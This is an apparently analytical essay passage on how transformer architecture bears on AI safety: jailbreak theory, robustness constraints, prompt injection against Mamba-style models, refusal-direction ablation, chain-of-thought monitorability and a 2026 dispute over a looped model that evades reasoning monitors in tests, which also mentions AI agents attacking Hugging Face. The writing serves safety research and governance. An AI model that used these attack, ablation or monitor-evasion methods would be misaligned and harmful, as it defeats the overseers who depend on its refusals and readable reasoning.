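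Jiang and Haghtalab leave out $\varepsilon$ to simplify their formulas, but the proof depends on it. Suppose a vector has one entry, and a block with RMSNorm adds three times the normalized value to its input. Without $\varepsilon$, the normalized value is always 1 or −1, so the block can't output anything between −3 and 3. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, the normalized value moves smoothly from −1 to 1, and an input of about 0.0011 gives an output of 1. Every output then has a corresponding input, but some of those inputs may never occur in ordinary use.

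Several components are not guaranteed to be surjective on their own, so there may be outputs that no input can produce. If all the weights leading from a ReLU layer to one output entry are positive, that entry can't fall below its bias. The same applies to GELU, with a slightly lower limit. In softmax attention, some weights make a token attend to itself much less as its vector grows, which keeps the output bounded whenever the first token's output is bounded. A simple linear attention layer, however, is surjective for almost all weights. These differences give little protection in practice, because pre-norm transformers place all these components in blocks that are surjective.

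A post-norm block normalizes its output, so it can produce only vectors on a fixed surface. This hardly restricts what the model can write, since pre-norm models also normalize the final vector before computing the logits. A more important question is whether a post-norm model is surjective, meaning that it can produce every vector on the surface. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that a single block is surjective for almost all weights if it contains a particular kind of GELU network without biases. Near zero, such a block acts like an invertible linear map, so it can produce short vectors in every direction, and normalization then discards their length. The proof doesn't extend to a stack of blocks, because later blocks receive only vectors on the surface, which aren't near zero. Whether complete post-norm models are surjective is therefore an open question. Even if they aren't, the outputs they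 can't reach may be harmless ones.

### From the theorem to jailbreaks

The theorem assumes an attacker can choose the vector at every position, but a chatbot's user can choose only tokens. Llama 2 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about $10^{45}$ prompts of ten tokens. These prompts produce a finite number of final vectors, which can't fill the model's 4,096-dimensional space. An attacker needs only one of the many vectors that make the desired token most likely, but the theorem doesn't show that any prompt produces one.

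The user also can't choose the inputs at the positions where the model writes its answer, because the model feeds its own output back in. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that surjectivity fails in a simplified version of this loop, in which the output vector $b_1$ becomes the next input and produces $b_2$. Each block adds only a bounded amount, so the two vectors can't differ by more than some constant $C$:

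$$\|b_2-b_1\|\le C$$

For example, the model can't produce a zero vector followed by one longer than $C$. The paper describes this lack of surjectivity as arguably reassuring, since surjectivity could have meant a wider vulnerability. However, the bound doesn't rule out any particular text. After a final RMSNorm, the most likely token depends only on the vector's direction, and two short vectors can point in any two directions without breaking the bound.

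Even when a suitable input exists, an attacker has to find it. Jiang and Haghtalab searched for input vectors that would make GPT-2's last layer produce chosen text, using gradient descent to adjust one position at a time. They succeeded with all 45 targets: 20 sentences from 2025 news articles and 25 sequences of up to 50 random words. Each token took about ten seconds on one GPU. So the search is easy in this small model for someone who can set the vectors directly, but that person usually has the model's weights too, and could weaken its refusals more simply by steering or retraining it.

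The theorem doesn't show how to find a prompt made of tokens. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge this, but argue that attackers need to succeed only some of the time, and that the large number of known jailbreaks suggests computation is rarely the obstacle. This is a good argument, although the evidence for it comes from the jailbreaks rather than the theorem.

A model isn't dangerous just because it can produce any output. A block that adds nothing, $g(x)=x$, is surjective but only returns its input. An attacker who has to specify a harmful text in advance learns nothing by getting it back. Jiang and Haghtalab accept this, but describe two cases where the risk is greater. An attacker may know exactly which movement would make a robot cause damage, and need only get the robot to perform it. With a chatbot, an attacker may need to force only an opening such as "Sure, the answer is", after which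 the model supplies information the attacker didn't have. Whether it does so depends on its training, which the theorem doesn't cover.

Another objection is that softmax gives every token some probability, so random sampling could already produce any text. Jiang and Haghtalab reply that their result also concerns deterministic decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token. They conclude that safety training alone is not a sufficient defence, and contrast it with filters that check a model's output. The theorem gives this conclusion some support, since no choice of weights can make an output vector unreachable in a pre-norm model. But it can't show that one pre-norm model is easier to jailbreak than another, because it applies equally to both.

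### Lipschitz bounds

An architecture could instead limit how fast the output changes. A function $f$ has a Lipschitz bound $K$ if, for any two inputs,

$$\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\|\le K\,\|x_1-x_2\|$$

A surjective function can still have a tight bound. For $g(x)=x$, the bound is 1.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains how to turn such a bound $K$ into a guarantee for a classifier. If the top class leads the next by a margin $m$, no change to the input smaller than $m/(K\sqrt2)$ can alter the decision. With a margin of 2, this distance is 1.41 for $K=1$ and 0.014 for $K=100$. The guarantee needs only one run of the model and covers every attack within that distance, including new ones. Adversarial training offers no such guarantee. However, the guarantee covers only the decision's stability, so the decision can still be wrong.

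It is hard to bound how much a change in a transformer's input can change its output, because the bounds of successive blocks multiply. If a block has a bound of 1, adding its output to the residual stream gives a combined bound of 2. After the 64 blocks of a model like Llama 2 7B, the bound would reach $2^{64}$, or about $1.8\times10^{19}$. Softmax attention has no finite bound unless its inputs are limited in size, because the input determines both the attention weights and the values they multiply.

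Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, changed the architecture to make a bound possible. They replaced the plain sum with a weighted average, where $N$ is the number of layers:

$$h_{i+1} = \frac{N-1}{N}\,h_i + \frac1N\,F_i(h_i)$$

They also divided attention scores by $d_{\text{head}}$ instead of $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, removed the normalization layers, and limited the size of the weight matrices after every training step. The table gives results for 145-million-parameter models trained on web text. Accuracy is the share of next tokens that the model predicted correctly.

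| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Loss | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard baseline | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 3.280 | 148,480 |
| Tight limit on weights | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 5.047 | 14 |
| Looser limit | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 3.567 | 292 |
| Loosest limit | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 3.280 | 160 |

Limiting the upper bound on the model's sensitivity to 10 nearly halved accuracy and raised perplexity from about 27 to 156. Matching the baseline took four times as much text and a bound of $10^{264}$, which is too large to give a useful guarantee. The model's real sensitivity may be much lower, because the bound combines the worst case for every layer.

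The constraints also reduced the largest activation from 148,480 to 160 with no loss of accuracy, even though the model had no normalization layers. Newhouse and colleagues suggest that such models might work well at low numerical precision, but they have not tested this. The same modified architecture diverged during training without limits on the weights.

The drop in accuracy did not appear on an easier task. A transformer trained on Shakespeare's works, with a bound below 2, reached a loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a standard model that may have been poorly tuned. The main experiments tested attacks only on small image classifiers. Of two networks with about 45% accuracy, the one with a bound of 15.2 kept more of its accuracy under attack than the one with a bound of 7,619, though the two also used different optimizers. The experiments therefore show how a bound affects a language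 model's accuracy, but not whether it prevents jailbreaks.

Even a tight bound would be hard to apply to text, because replacing one word can move its embedding a long way. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes measuring distance instead by the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced. Researchers have used this measure to train convolutional text classifiers with a bound of 1. But many jailbreaks rewrite the whole request, which takes many edits. Removing the word "not" takes only a few edits, even though it often should change the answer.

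Image models have come further, and *LipNeXt* (2026) describes networks with billions of parameters that have guarantees of this kind. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer whose guarantees cover distances comparable to those for convolutional models.

### Monotone feed-forward layers

Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, constrain the direction of change instead of its size. A function is monotone if raising any of its inputs never lowers any of its outputs. A feed-forward network has this property if none of its weights are negative and its activation function never decreases. They apply such a network $g$ to a set of chosen directions in the residual stream, the rows of a fixed matrix $A$:

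$$F(h) = h + A^{\dagger}\,g(Ah), \qquad AA^{\dagger}=I$$

Monotone feed-forward layers are meant to ensure that strengthening a warning or safety instruction doesn't weaken its effect later in the network. In an ordinary feed-forward layer, a feature for "this is fiction" could have a negative weight and cancel a feature for "this is dangerous". A monotone layer can't do this along the chosen directions. Attention remains unconstrained, so it can still handle negation and exceptions. SwiGLU would not be monotone even with positive weights, because Swish dips below zero and multiplying two negative projections gives a positive result.

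Cooper and colleagues tested the design in T5-small, a model with about 60 million parameters, on summarizing news articles. For each of 100 articles, their HotFlip attack used the gradient to find the five most influential tokens and replace them with tokens chosen to make the summary worse. The table compares the pretrained model with two fine-tuned versions, using ROUGE-L, which is higher when a summary matches a reference more closely.

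| Model | Successful attacks | Average increase in loss | Relative increase | ROUGE-L without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 69% | 0.42 | 21.3% | 26.6 |
| Fine-tuned | 63% | 0.35 | 16.2% | 25.0 |
| Fine-tuned with monotone layers | 19% | 0.14 | 5.2% | 24.2 |

The headline result is a fall in attack success from about 69% to 19%. The ordinary fine-tuned model, at 63%, is a fairer baseline, and the difference is still large. However, an attack counts as successful if it makes the summary worse, which Cooper and colleagues define in one place as a drop of more than 10% in ROUGE-L and in another as a rise of more than 10% in loss. Neither definition involves a harmful request or a refusal, so the result isn't evidence about jailbreaks, although the paper presents it as relevant to them.

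Monotone layers also reduce performance more than the ROUGE-L scores indicate. Final validation loss was 2.54 with them and 2.21 without them, a gap about eight times as large as Shazeer's gain from SwiGLU. The higher starting loss makes a 10% rise in loss slightly harder to reach, but this can't explain the whole result, since the absolute increase in loss under attack also fell by 60%.

More seriously, the monotone layers may only have made the attack worse at finding weaknesses. Cooper and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to saturation, where some neurons reach a flat part of their activation function and pass back almost no gradient. HotFlip relies on that gradient to choose its replacements. The same problem undermined several early defences for image models. The explanation also assumes that the activation function flattens for large inputs, but ReLU does not.

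The second attack searched for short strings that would disrupt any article, testing candidates directly instead of following gradients. It raised the loss by less than 1% in all three models, so it was too weak to settle the question. Repeating HotFlip with two more random seeds gave identical results, but these runs used the same trained models, so they don't measure variation between training runs. A stronger test would attack the monotone model with the replacements that damaged the ordinary model's summaries, and would also use a gradient-free search tailored to each article.

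### Comparing jailbreak rates across architectures

No published study seems to have compared how often jailbreaks succeed against language models that differ only in their attention or normalization and received the same safety training. Related experiments show that architecture can create particular weaknesses, but that some weaknesses appear in very different architectures.

*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) comes closest to a matched comparison. It compares Mamba-2.8b, a state-space model, with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of the same size trained on the same data. Each new token determines how much of Mamba's fixed-size state survives. If six tokens in a row each keep only a tenth of the state, a millionth of it remains, whereas a transformer can still attend to the earlier tokens.

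Le Mercier and colleagues inserted short phrases designed to erase the internal state Mamba uses to retain earlier text, then asked questions about the text that came before. Mamba's accuracy was 61.5% without the phrases, where guessing would give 50%. Five of the seven phrases significantly lowered it, by 5 to 8 percentage points. Pythia, a transformer, showed no consistent loss, but its accuracy was already close to guessing and had little room to fall. SmolLM3-3B, a stronger transformer, stayed almost perfect, but its training also differed. There is good reason to expect this weakness in state-space models like Mamba, because they rely on such a state to retain what they have read. The weakness could matter for safety if an agent forgot a restriction it had read earlier, but the experiment measured memory, not refusal.

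In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model is processing. One test added a combination of phrases to the attack, including a fake completed answer and an instruction to ignore earlier text. This raised the attack's success score from 0.49 to 0.74 in Jamba-1.7-Mini, which mixes Mamba and attention layers, but lowered it from 0.27 to 0.17 in Llama 3.3 70B, a transformer. Differences in training, rather than architecture, could explain much of this contrast. The fake answer alone multiplied the score by about 1.46 in both models, and the fall in Llama came from the instruction to ignore earlier text.

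Removing attention doesn't by itself prevent jailbreaks. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, found that an attack that forces the start of the reply succeeded 98.0% of the time on Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has no attention layers. They also found that the direction representing refusal in Llama 3.1 8B corresponds to one in Falcon-Mamba after a rotation of the whole space. Removing the corresponding direction made Falcon-Mamba answer harmful requests, while removing a random direction had much less effect. The link was weaker in a recurrent model, RWKV-6. The results suggest that safety training can produce a similar point of attack in very different networks, but they don't show which architecture is safest, because the models also differ in their training.

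Researchers can't fill the gap by collecting jailbreak rates from separate papers, because the rates depend heavily on how each study counts a success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into languages with little training data and tested three open models. The average success rate was 96.0% when they searched the replies for keywords and 2.7% when another language model judged them. The rates also depend on the number of attempts. When the researchers sent each harmful request 100 times without any jailbreak, at least one attempt succeeded for every request by the keyword method, and for half of the requests according to the model judge. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks.

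Pairs of models suitable for testing how architecture affects adversarial robustness may already exist. *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs* (2026) reports pre-norm and post-norm models with validation losses of 2.7603 and 2.7607, so the two predict text about equally well. Researchers could give both models the same safety training, then attack each with the same number of attempts and score the responses with the same judge. They would need to optimize attacks separately for each model, since prompts developed on one might exploit weaknesses that the other doesn't share. The models that Qiu and colleagues trained with and without gated attention would allow a similar test, including whether adversarial suffixes that capture attention work equally well when a gate can reduce a head's output.

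## Whether safety teams should have a say in architecture decisions

Safety teams usually study a model after a research team has chosen its architecture. The argument for involving them earlier has four premises: architecture affects safety properties, changing it after pretraining is expensive, similarly capable alternatives exist, and developers can measure the effects in small runs before choosing.

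Architecture clearly affects what happens inside a model. In matched models, changing the normalization greatly lowered the peak activation, and gated attention removed most attention sinks. The best evidence about behaviour comes from image classifiers, where batch normalization lowered robust accuracy in every comparison of networks that weren't adversarially trained. Data and post-training may matter more, though. When Huang and colleagues tried to make an image classifier more robust, better training helped about twice as much as a new design. Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. Even so, a small improvement from architecture is worth having if it has almost no downside.

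Developers can sometimes undo an architecture choice after pretraining, as Baroni and colleagues did by removing GPT-2's LayerNorm, or adapt their tools to it, as engineers do when they compress models with outliers. But nobody seems to have removed normalization from a large current model. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues in *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) that a company can abandon an unsuitable architecture more cheaply early in its research.

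Some alternatives do not reduce capability. Sandwich normalization and gated attention matched or improved perplexity in controlled runs. Other constraints reduce capability substantially, such as the tight Lipschitz bound that nearly halved a small language model's accuracy.

The premise about small runs is the weakest of the four. Gates removed most sinks at 7 and 15 billion parameters but had no clear effect at one million. SoLU made neurons look much less readable in the largest model tested than in the smaller ones. A small model may also be too weak for a meaningful test of deception. Small runs are most useful for measuring quantities that researchers have already tracked across several model sizes.

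### Weight-sparse transformers as a test of cost

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI measured how much capability a developer would have to give up for a model that people can understand. They trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. A neuron in an ordinary model reads from and writes to every dimension of the residual stream. If each neuron has only a few connections, the model has less room to spread one concept over many dimensions.

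They trained GPT-2-style models on Python code. After every optimizer step, they kept only the $k$ largest entries of each weight matrix $W$:

$$W_{ij} \leftarrow \begin{cases} W_{ij} & \text{if } |W_{ij}| \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest in } W \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training began with all the weights, and $k$ then fell gradually to its target. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. The researchers also set three quarters of the activations to zero at each point where a block reads, computes or writes.

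To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer, while everything outside the circuit was frozen at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same pretraining loss.

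The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a researcher could plausibly check all their other uses.

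Another circuit determines whether to close a nested list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over the text, and a second compares the average with an attention sink, which acts as a threshold. This suggested that the model might fail on long lists, because two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100. The full model did fail on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new failure is much better evidence of understanding than a small circuit alone.

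These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of equal capability. At the lower figure, a training run that takes a month would take more than eight years on the same hardware. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues could not scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they think the method is unlikely ever to reach frontier capability. The circuits they examined by hand were chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

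Even these sparse models are only partly interpretable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of their nonzero weights can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. But Gao, Rajaram and colleagues found that the circuits for more complex tasks often spread a concept over several neurons that also have other functions.

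A safety team could not reasonably demand this sparse design for a commercial model, but it could use a sparse model to study a commercial one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained a small sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps, called bridges, that translate activations between the two models before every block. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues suggest training such a companion model on a narrow but important subject, such as refusal or deception. If that worked, safety researchers would gain some of the benefit of the sparse design without needing a say in the main model's architecture.

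### Other designs meant to be readable

Weight sparsity is an extreme case. In a 2026 survey, Gao, Meng and colleagues cover a wider range of designs, which they call intrinsically interpretable and group under five principles. In these designs, the readable parts lie on the path that computes the output, so changing them changes what the model does.

| Principle | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
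| Transparent functions | Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a visible curve for each connection | Slow and unstable training at larger sizes |
| Human concepts | Concept bottlenecks, which predict named concepts and base the answer on them | Loss of information that the concepts don't cover |
| Separable representations | Backpack models, which add up fixed vectors for the senses of each word | Difficulty when senses interact in complex ways |
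| Separate modules | Mixture-of-experts models with simpler or more specialized experts | Harder routing and training |
| Sparsity | Weight-sparse transformers | Harder training and possible loss of capability |

A concept bottleneck shows why readability and capability can conflict. Suppose a model must score each request on two concepts, "weapon" and "fiction", and use only those scores to decide whether to refuse. A reviewer could see the basis for every decision, but the model would do badly on requests that involve anything else. Hybrid versions recover performance by adding a second path of unnamed vectors. Some developers train the model to keep the named concepts out of that path, but a dangerous concept that nobody named could still pass through it.

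Gao, Meng and colleagues are optimistic that interpretability and performance can coexist, but most of the designs they reviewed have been tested only at small or moderate scale. The field also has no accepted measure of success. Researchers often report sparsity or modularity instead, but a sparse feature can still have several unrelated meanings.

Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, want developers to make interpretability a design constraint from the start. They propose modular, sparse architectures that keep permanent records of internal states for outside auditors. They also warn of "explanation theater", in which a convincing account of a model fails under scrutiny. They accept that their constraints reduce raw capacity, but they do not train a model to show by how much.

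Interpretability researchers would also need to offer more practical advice than they usually have. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field could replace some of the trial and error in architecture design by linking each choice to its effects. But it cites an earlier analysis which found that most citations to interpretability papers did not credit the work with any change to training, architecture or evaluation.

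### The request to protect written reasoning

The best-known call to consider safety in architecture decisions concerns models' written reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor, usually another model, can read this text and flag signs of misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call this a new and fragile opportunity in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The roughly forty authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations.

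Their argument starts from the structure of the transformer. Within one pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from the last layer can get back to the first only if the model writes a token and then reads it. A 32-layer model can therefore do at most 32 layers of work in sequence before it has to write something down. On a hard enough task, some of the reasoning must pass through the text, and pretraining on human writing makes that text understandable by default.

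Korbak and colleagues recognize that a model's written reasoning may not reveal everything. A model could do the incriminating part within a single pass, and some harmful acts need little reasoning. But an architecture that feeds hidden vectors back into itself would remove the need to write any reasoning down. Korbak and colleagues ask developers to weigh monitorability alongside capability and other safety results. For example, developers might consider whether to proceed with an architecture whose reasoning people can't monitor, and explain the decision in the system card, the safety document published with a model. The request doesn't give safety staff a vote or forbid any design.

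The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, went slightly further in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). It recommends that, all else equal, developers prefer architectures that need written reasoning until interpretability methods offer similar insight. For instance, a developer might turn down a slight capability gain that would make the reasoning much harder to read. The Forum adds that other considerations may override the recommendation.

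Developers can measure some of what they would lose. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes using a language model to score written reasoning for legibility, or how easily a reader can follow it, and coverage, or how much of the necessary reasoning it contains. These scores require a trained model. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers a measure that developers can calculate before training. It counts the longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through readable text, where each operation combines two numbers into one. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of $d$ entries and a text of $n$ tokens, the depth is roughly

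$$D \approx L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+17\big)$$

Llama 2 7B has 32 layers and 4,096 entries per vector. With 4,096 tokens, the formula gives $32\times(48+12+17)=2{,}464$. The other two rows of the table show results for hypothetical variants, calculated the same way.

| Design | Layers in sequence without text | Opaque depth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 2,464 |
| The same, with 16 of its layers run four times | 80 | 6,160 |
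| The same, feeding its final vector back for 1,000 steps | 32,000 | 2,464,000 |

Redwood Research found that no open model with written reasoning scored above 17,000, so the measure clearly separates ordinary models from those that reason at length in hidden vectors. It is less reliable for smaller differences. Redwood Research attributes DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high figure to a flaw in the definition, because long chains of operations that take very little compute inflate the count. The measure also does not account for post-training, which can make written reasoning less readable without any change in architecture.

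### The dispute over Astra

The first prominent test of the request came in September 2026. Kahn (2026) writes in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model …* that The Information had revealed that Astra used recurrent depth, a design also known as a looped transformer. Such a model runs some of its layers several times before it writes a token. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50–90% less compute. The design also hides part of the reasoning, which makes it harder for competitors to train their own models on it.

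Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. The published texts give little support for calling it a red line. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to weigh monitorability, the Forum's norm applies only when all else is equal, and neither sets a maximum model depth.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who co-wrote the 2025 request, replied that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a long commentary on the episode, quotes the exchange. A factor of two is much smaller than the 1,000-fold increase in the last row of the table, but it isn't negligible. Redwood Research estimates that doubling the depth by looping would equal years of ordinary growth. OpenAI's researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible.

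Astra is nonetheless harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that Astra-class models could evade monitors of their written reasoning when told to try. In one test of models' ability to control their reasoning text on request, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors the model's actions, which are harder to disguise.

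OpenAI denies that the architecture caused the decline. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives three other reasons. Models increasingly mix reasoning with communication that developers have to supervise, they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them do more without writing anything. Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, found that across several generations, models that were better at solving problems without reasoning text also had more control over that text. The commentary replies that the drop is too large to come from capability alone, and Redwood Research thinks the public evidence is consistent with architecture having a significant effect. A matched ablation would help settle this, but only OpenAI could train Astra without the loop.

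Even if looping did little harm in Astra, it could make later decisions riskier. Once a developer has built a looped model, it can easily run the loop more times. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI's effects, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

Several OpenAI employees also want a commitment across laboratories. In Astra's system card, the company promised not to accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit", but it didn't define the limit, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* points out. Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI was discussing possible standards with outside organizations, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). In his essay, he calls for mandatory safety requirements that outside auditors,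 governments or international bodies could enforce.

### What safety frameworks require, and when

Most formal requirements take effect after developers choose an architecture. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches a High capability threshold before deploying it. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. Both duties depend on a model's capabilities, which nobody can measure before pretraining. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject its advice. A board committee oversees these decisions.

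In May 2026, OpenAI added a framework for legal compliance that covers California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) still describes its earlier framework as the foundation of its approach. Companies that sign the code must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's evaluations and safeguards. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that the report is due by the time the model reaches the market, long after the company has chosen an architecture.

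OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026 while it strengthened safeguards and revised its Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The pause shows that a lab can delay expensive work for safety reasons, but reinforcement learning normally starts from a pretrained model whose architecture is already fixed.

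It is unclear whether any laboratory gives safety staff a formal role before pretraining. Redwood Research asks companies to publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability when developing architectures, which suggests that outsiders can't yet see such policies. OpenAI's limit on looping is the best public sign that safety has influenced an architecture, but the company has not said who set the limit or whether the safety team could have insisted on a lower one.

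### Four forms of review

A laboratory that wanted to formalize this influence could choose among four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What happens before the main training run | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The research team shares its plan and the safety team comments | Research team |
| Required measurements | The research team also records an agreed set of safety results | Research team |
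| Joint approval | Both teams have to agree, and leadership settles disputes | Both teams |
| Veto | The safety team can stop the design | Safety team |

Notifying the safety team takes little effort and may be enough when nobody had thought about a side effect, but a busy research team can ignore its comments. Requiring measurements makes concerns harder to ignore, because a manager or auditor can later see what the research team knew when it chose the architecture. Joint approval gives the safety team bargaining power and makes senior leaders answerable for any disagreement, much as OpenAI's leadership already is when it rejects advice on deployment. A safety team with a veto would need enough evidence to justify stopping a project that may have taken months of work.

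Redwood Research's proposal extends the first two arrangements to outsiders. Companies would report the opaque depth of all their models near the frontier, including internal prototypes. Third parties could verify the figures through interviews and a whistleblower channel, without needing to see the architecture. Companies would also share stress tests, perhaps every six months or whenever a new design greatly increased the depth. In one such test, a model works on an ordinary task while secretly pursuing a harmful one, and researchers check whether a monitor catches it. They repeat the test after optimizing the prompt and again after training the model to hide its intent.

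How much say safety teams should have probably depends on how hard a choice would be to reverse. A poor normalization layer may make a model harder to compress or steer, but engineers can compensate in several ways. If models came to reason and communicate in hidden vectors instead of text, investigators would lose one of their main sources of evidence. Kahn reports that OpenAI and outside evaluators relied on written reasoning to reconstruct how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Joint approval is therefore easier to justify for a large increase in opaque depth than for an ordinary change to normalization.

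### Choosing between pre-norm and sandwich normalization

Suppose a lab plans to train a conventional model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The research team proposes plain pre-norm, and the lab requires measurements before it commits. The safety team asks for a comparison with ordinary sandwich normalization and with the QK variant, which normalizes the attention input only for queries and keys.

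They could train each design at 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, as Sun and colleagues did, but with three random seeds. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the nine runs would need

$$9\times 6\times(7\times10^{9})\times10^{11}\approx 3.8\times10^{22}$$

operations. The main run would need about $6.3\times10^{24}$, so the comparison would add 0.6% to the compute. Safety training and testing would add some more.

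In the published runs, both alternatives had slightly lower perplexity than pre-norm and far smaller peak activations. If the new runs showed the same, the research team would have reason to drop pre-norm on performance alone, and the safety team would have needed only notice of the decision, not a say in it.

The choice between the other two designs is harder. The QK variant's loss was about 0.02 higher than that of ordinary sandwich normalization, but its peak was almost six times lower. A low peak has little value in itself, so the laboratory would need to test the properties it is supposed to protect. The team would give every model the same safety training, round the weights, activations and stored keys and values to 4 bits, and count how many refusals each design loses. It would also compare how the designs respond to steering at equal changes in direction, and run jailbreaks optimized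 separately for each design. If the two designs performed alike on all these tests, the laboratory should choose ordinary sandwich normalization for its lower loss.

The team would also have to repeat the main measurements at a second size. Sandwich normalization doesn't guarantee a low peak, as Gemma 3's enormous activations show, so the result at 7 billion parameters might not hold at 70 billion.

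Opaque depth would be a misleading measure here. Normalizing a block's output requires summing the squares of its entries, which adds about 12 steps per block when the vector has 4,096 entries. This would raise the opaque depth of a model like Llama 2 7B by roughly 30%, although the extra steps only rescale a vector. A safety team that applied a depth limit mechanically might reject the design that normalizes block outputs, even though it has smaller outliers.

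The published evidence doesn't justify vetoing pre-norm. Researchers have shown that it produces larger activations, but not that an otherwise identical model with smaller activations keeps more of its refusals. If one design did better on the refusal tests and another had lower loss, someone would have to decide how much capability to give up, and joint approval would then be more useful than further measurement.

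### The case against a formal role

Architecture research involves far more experiments than a committee could review. Qiu and colleagues compared over 30 versions of gated attention, and most never became serious candidates for a large model. Reviewing each one would slow the research with almost no benefit to safety. A laboratory could limit review to the designs it plans to scale up, or to changes that pass a threshold, such as a large increase in opaque depth. Even limited review would cause some delay, which could also hold back safer designs.

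Competition is a harder problem. If looping halves the cost of running a model, a company that refuses to use it needs twice the hardware for the same work. Its customers may move to a competitor that accepts less monitoring, leaving the world no safer. This is a strong reason not to rely on one company's veto over recurrent depth. It is little reason to avoid comparing normalization layers, since the comparison takes few resources and the preferred design may also perform better. Competition is also why people on both sides of the Astra dispute favour shared standards.

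Poor measures could make formal review worse than none. A rule based on peak activation alone would have approved PreAffine, which lowered the peak in the residual stream but made the model lose more accuracy at 4 bits. Researchers under pressure to pass a review would also have a reason to improve the measured number without improving safety. Tests of the property that matters, such as refusals after compression, are harder to pass without improving safety, though they require more resources and happen later.

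Rules can also outlast the reasons for them. Korbak and colleagues warn that a firm commitment to preserve written reasoning in its current form could prevent better safety methods, such as training a model to reason in safer ways. A rule that treated today's transformer as the safe default could have the same effect on architecture. The policy writer Dean Ball has complained that communities form taboos and then panic at anything that resembles a violation, as he thinks they did over Astra. He still wants laws that give independent experts access to the facts, so that they can examine laboratories' architecture decisions and report to the government and the public.
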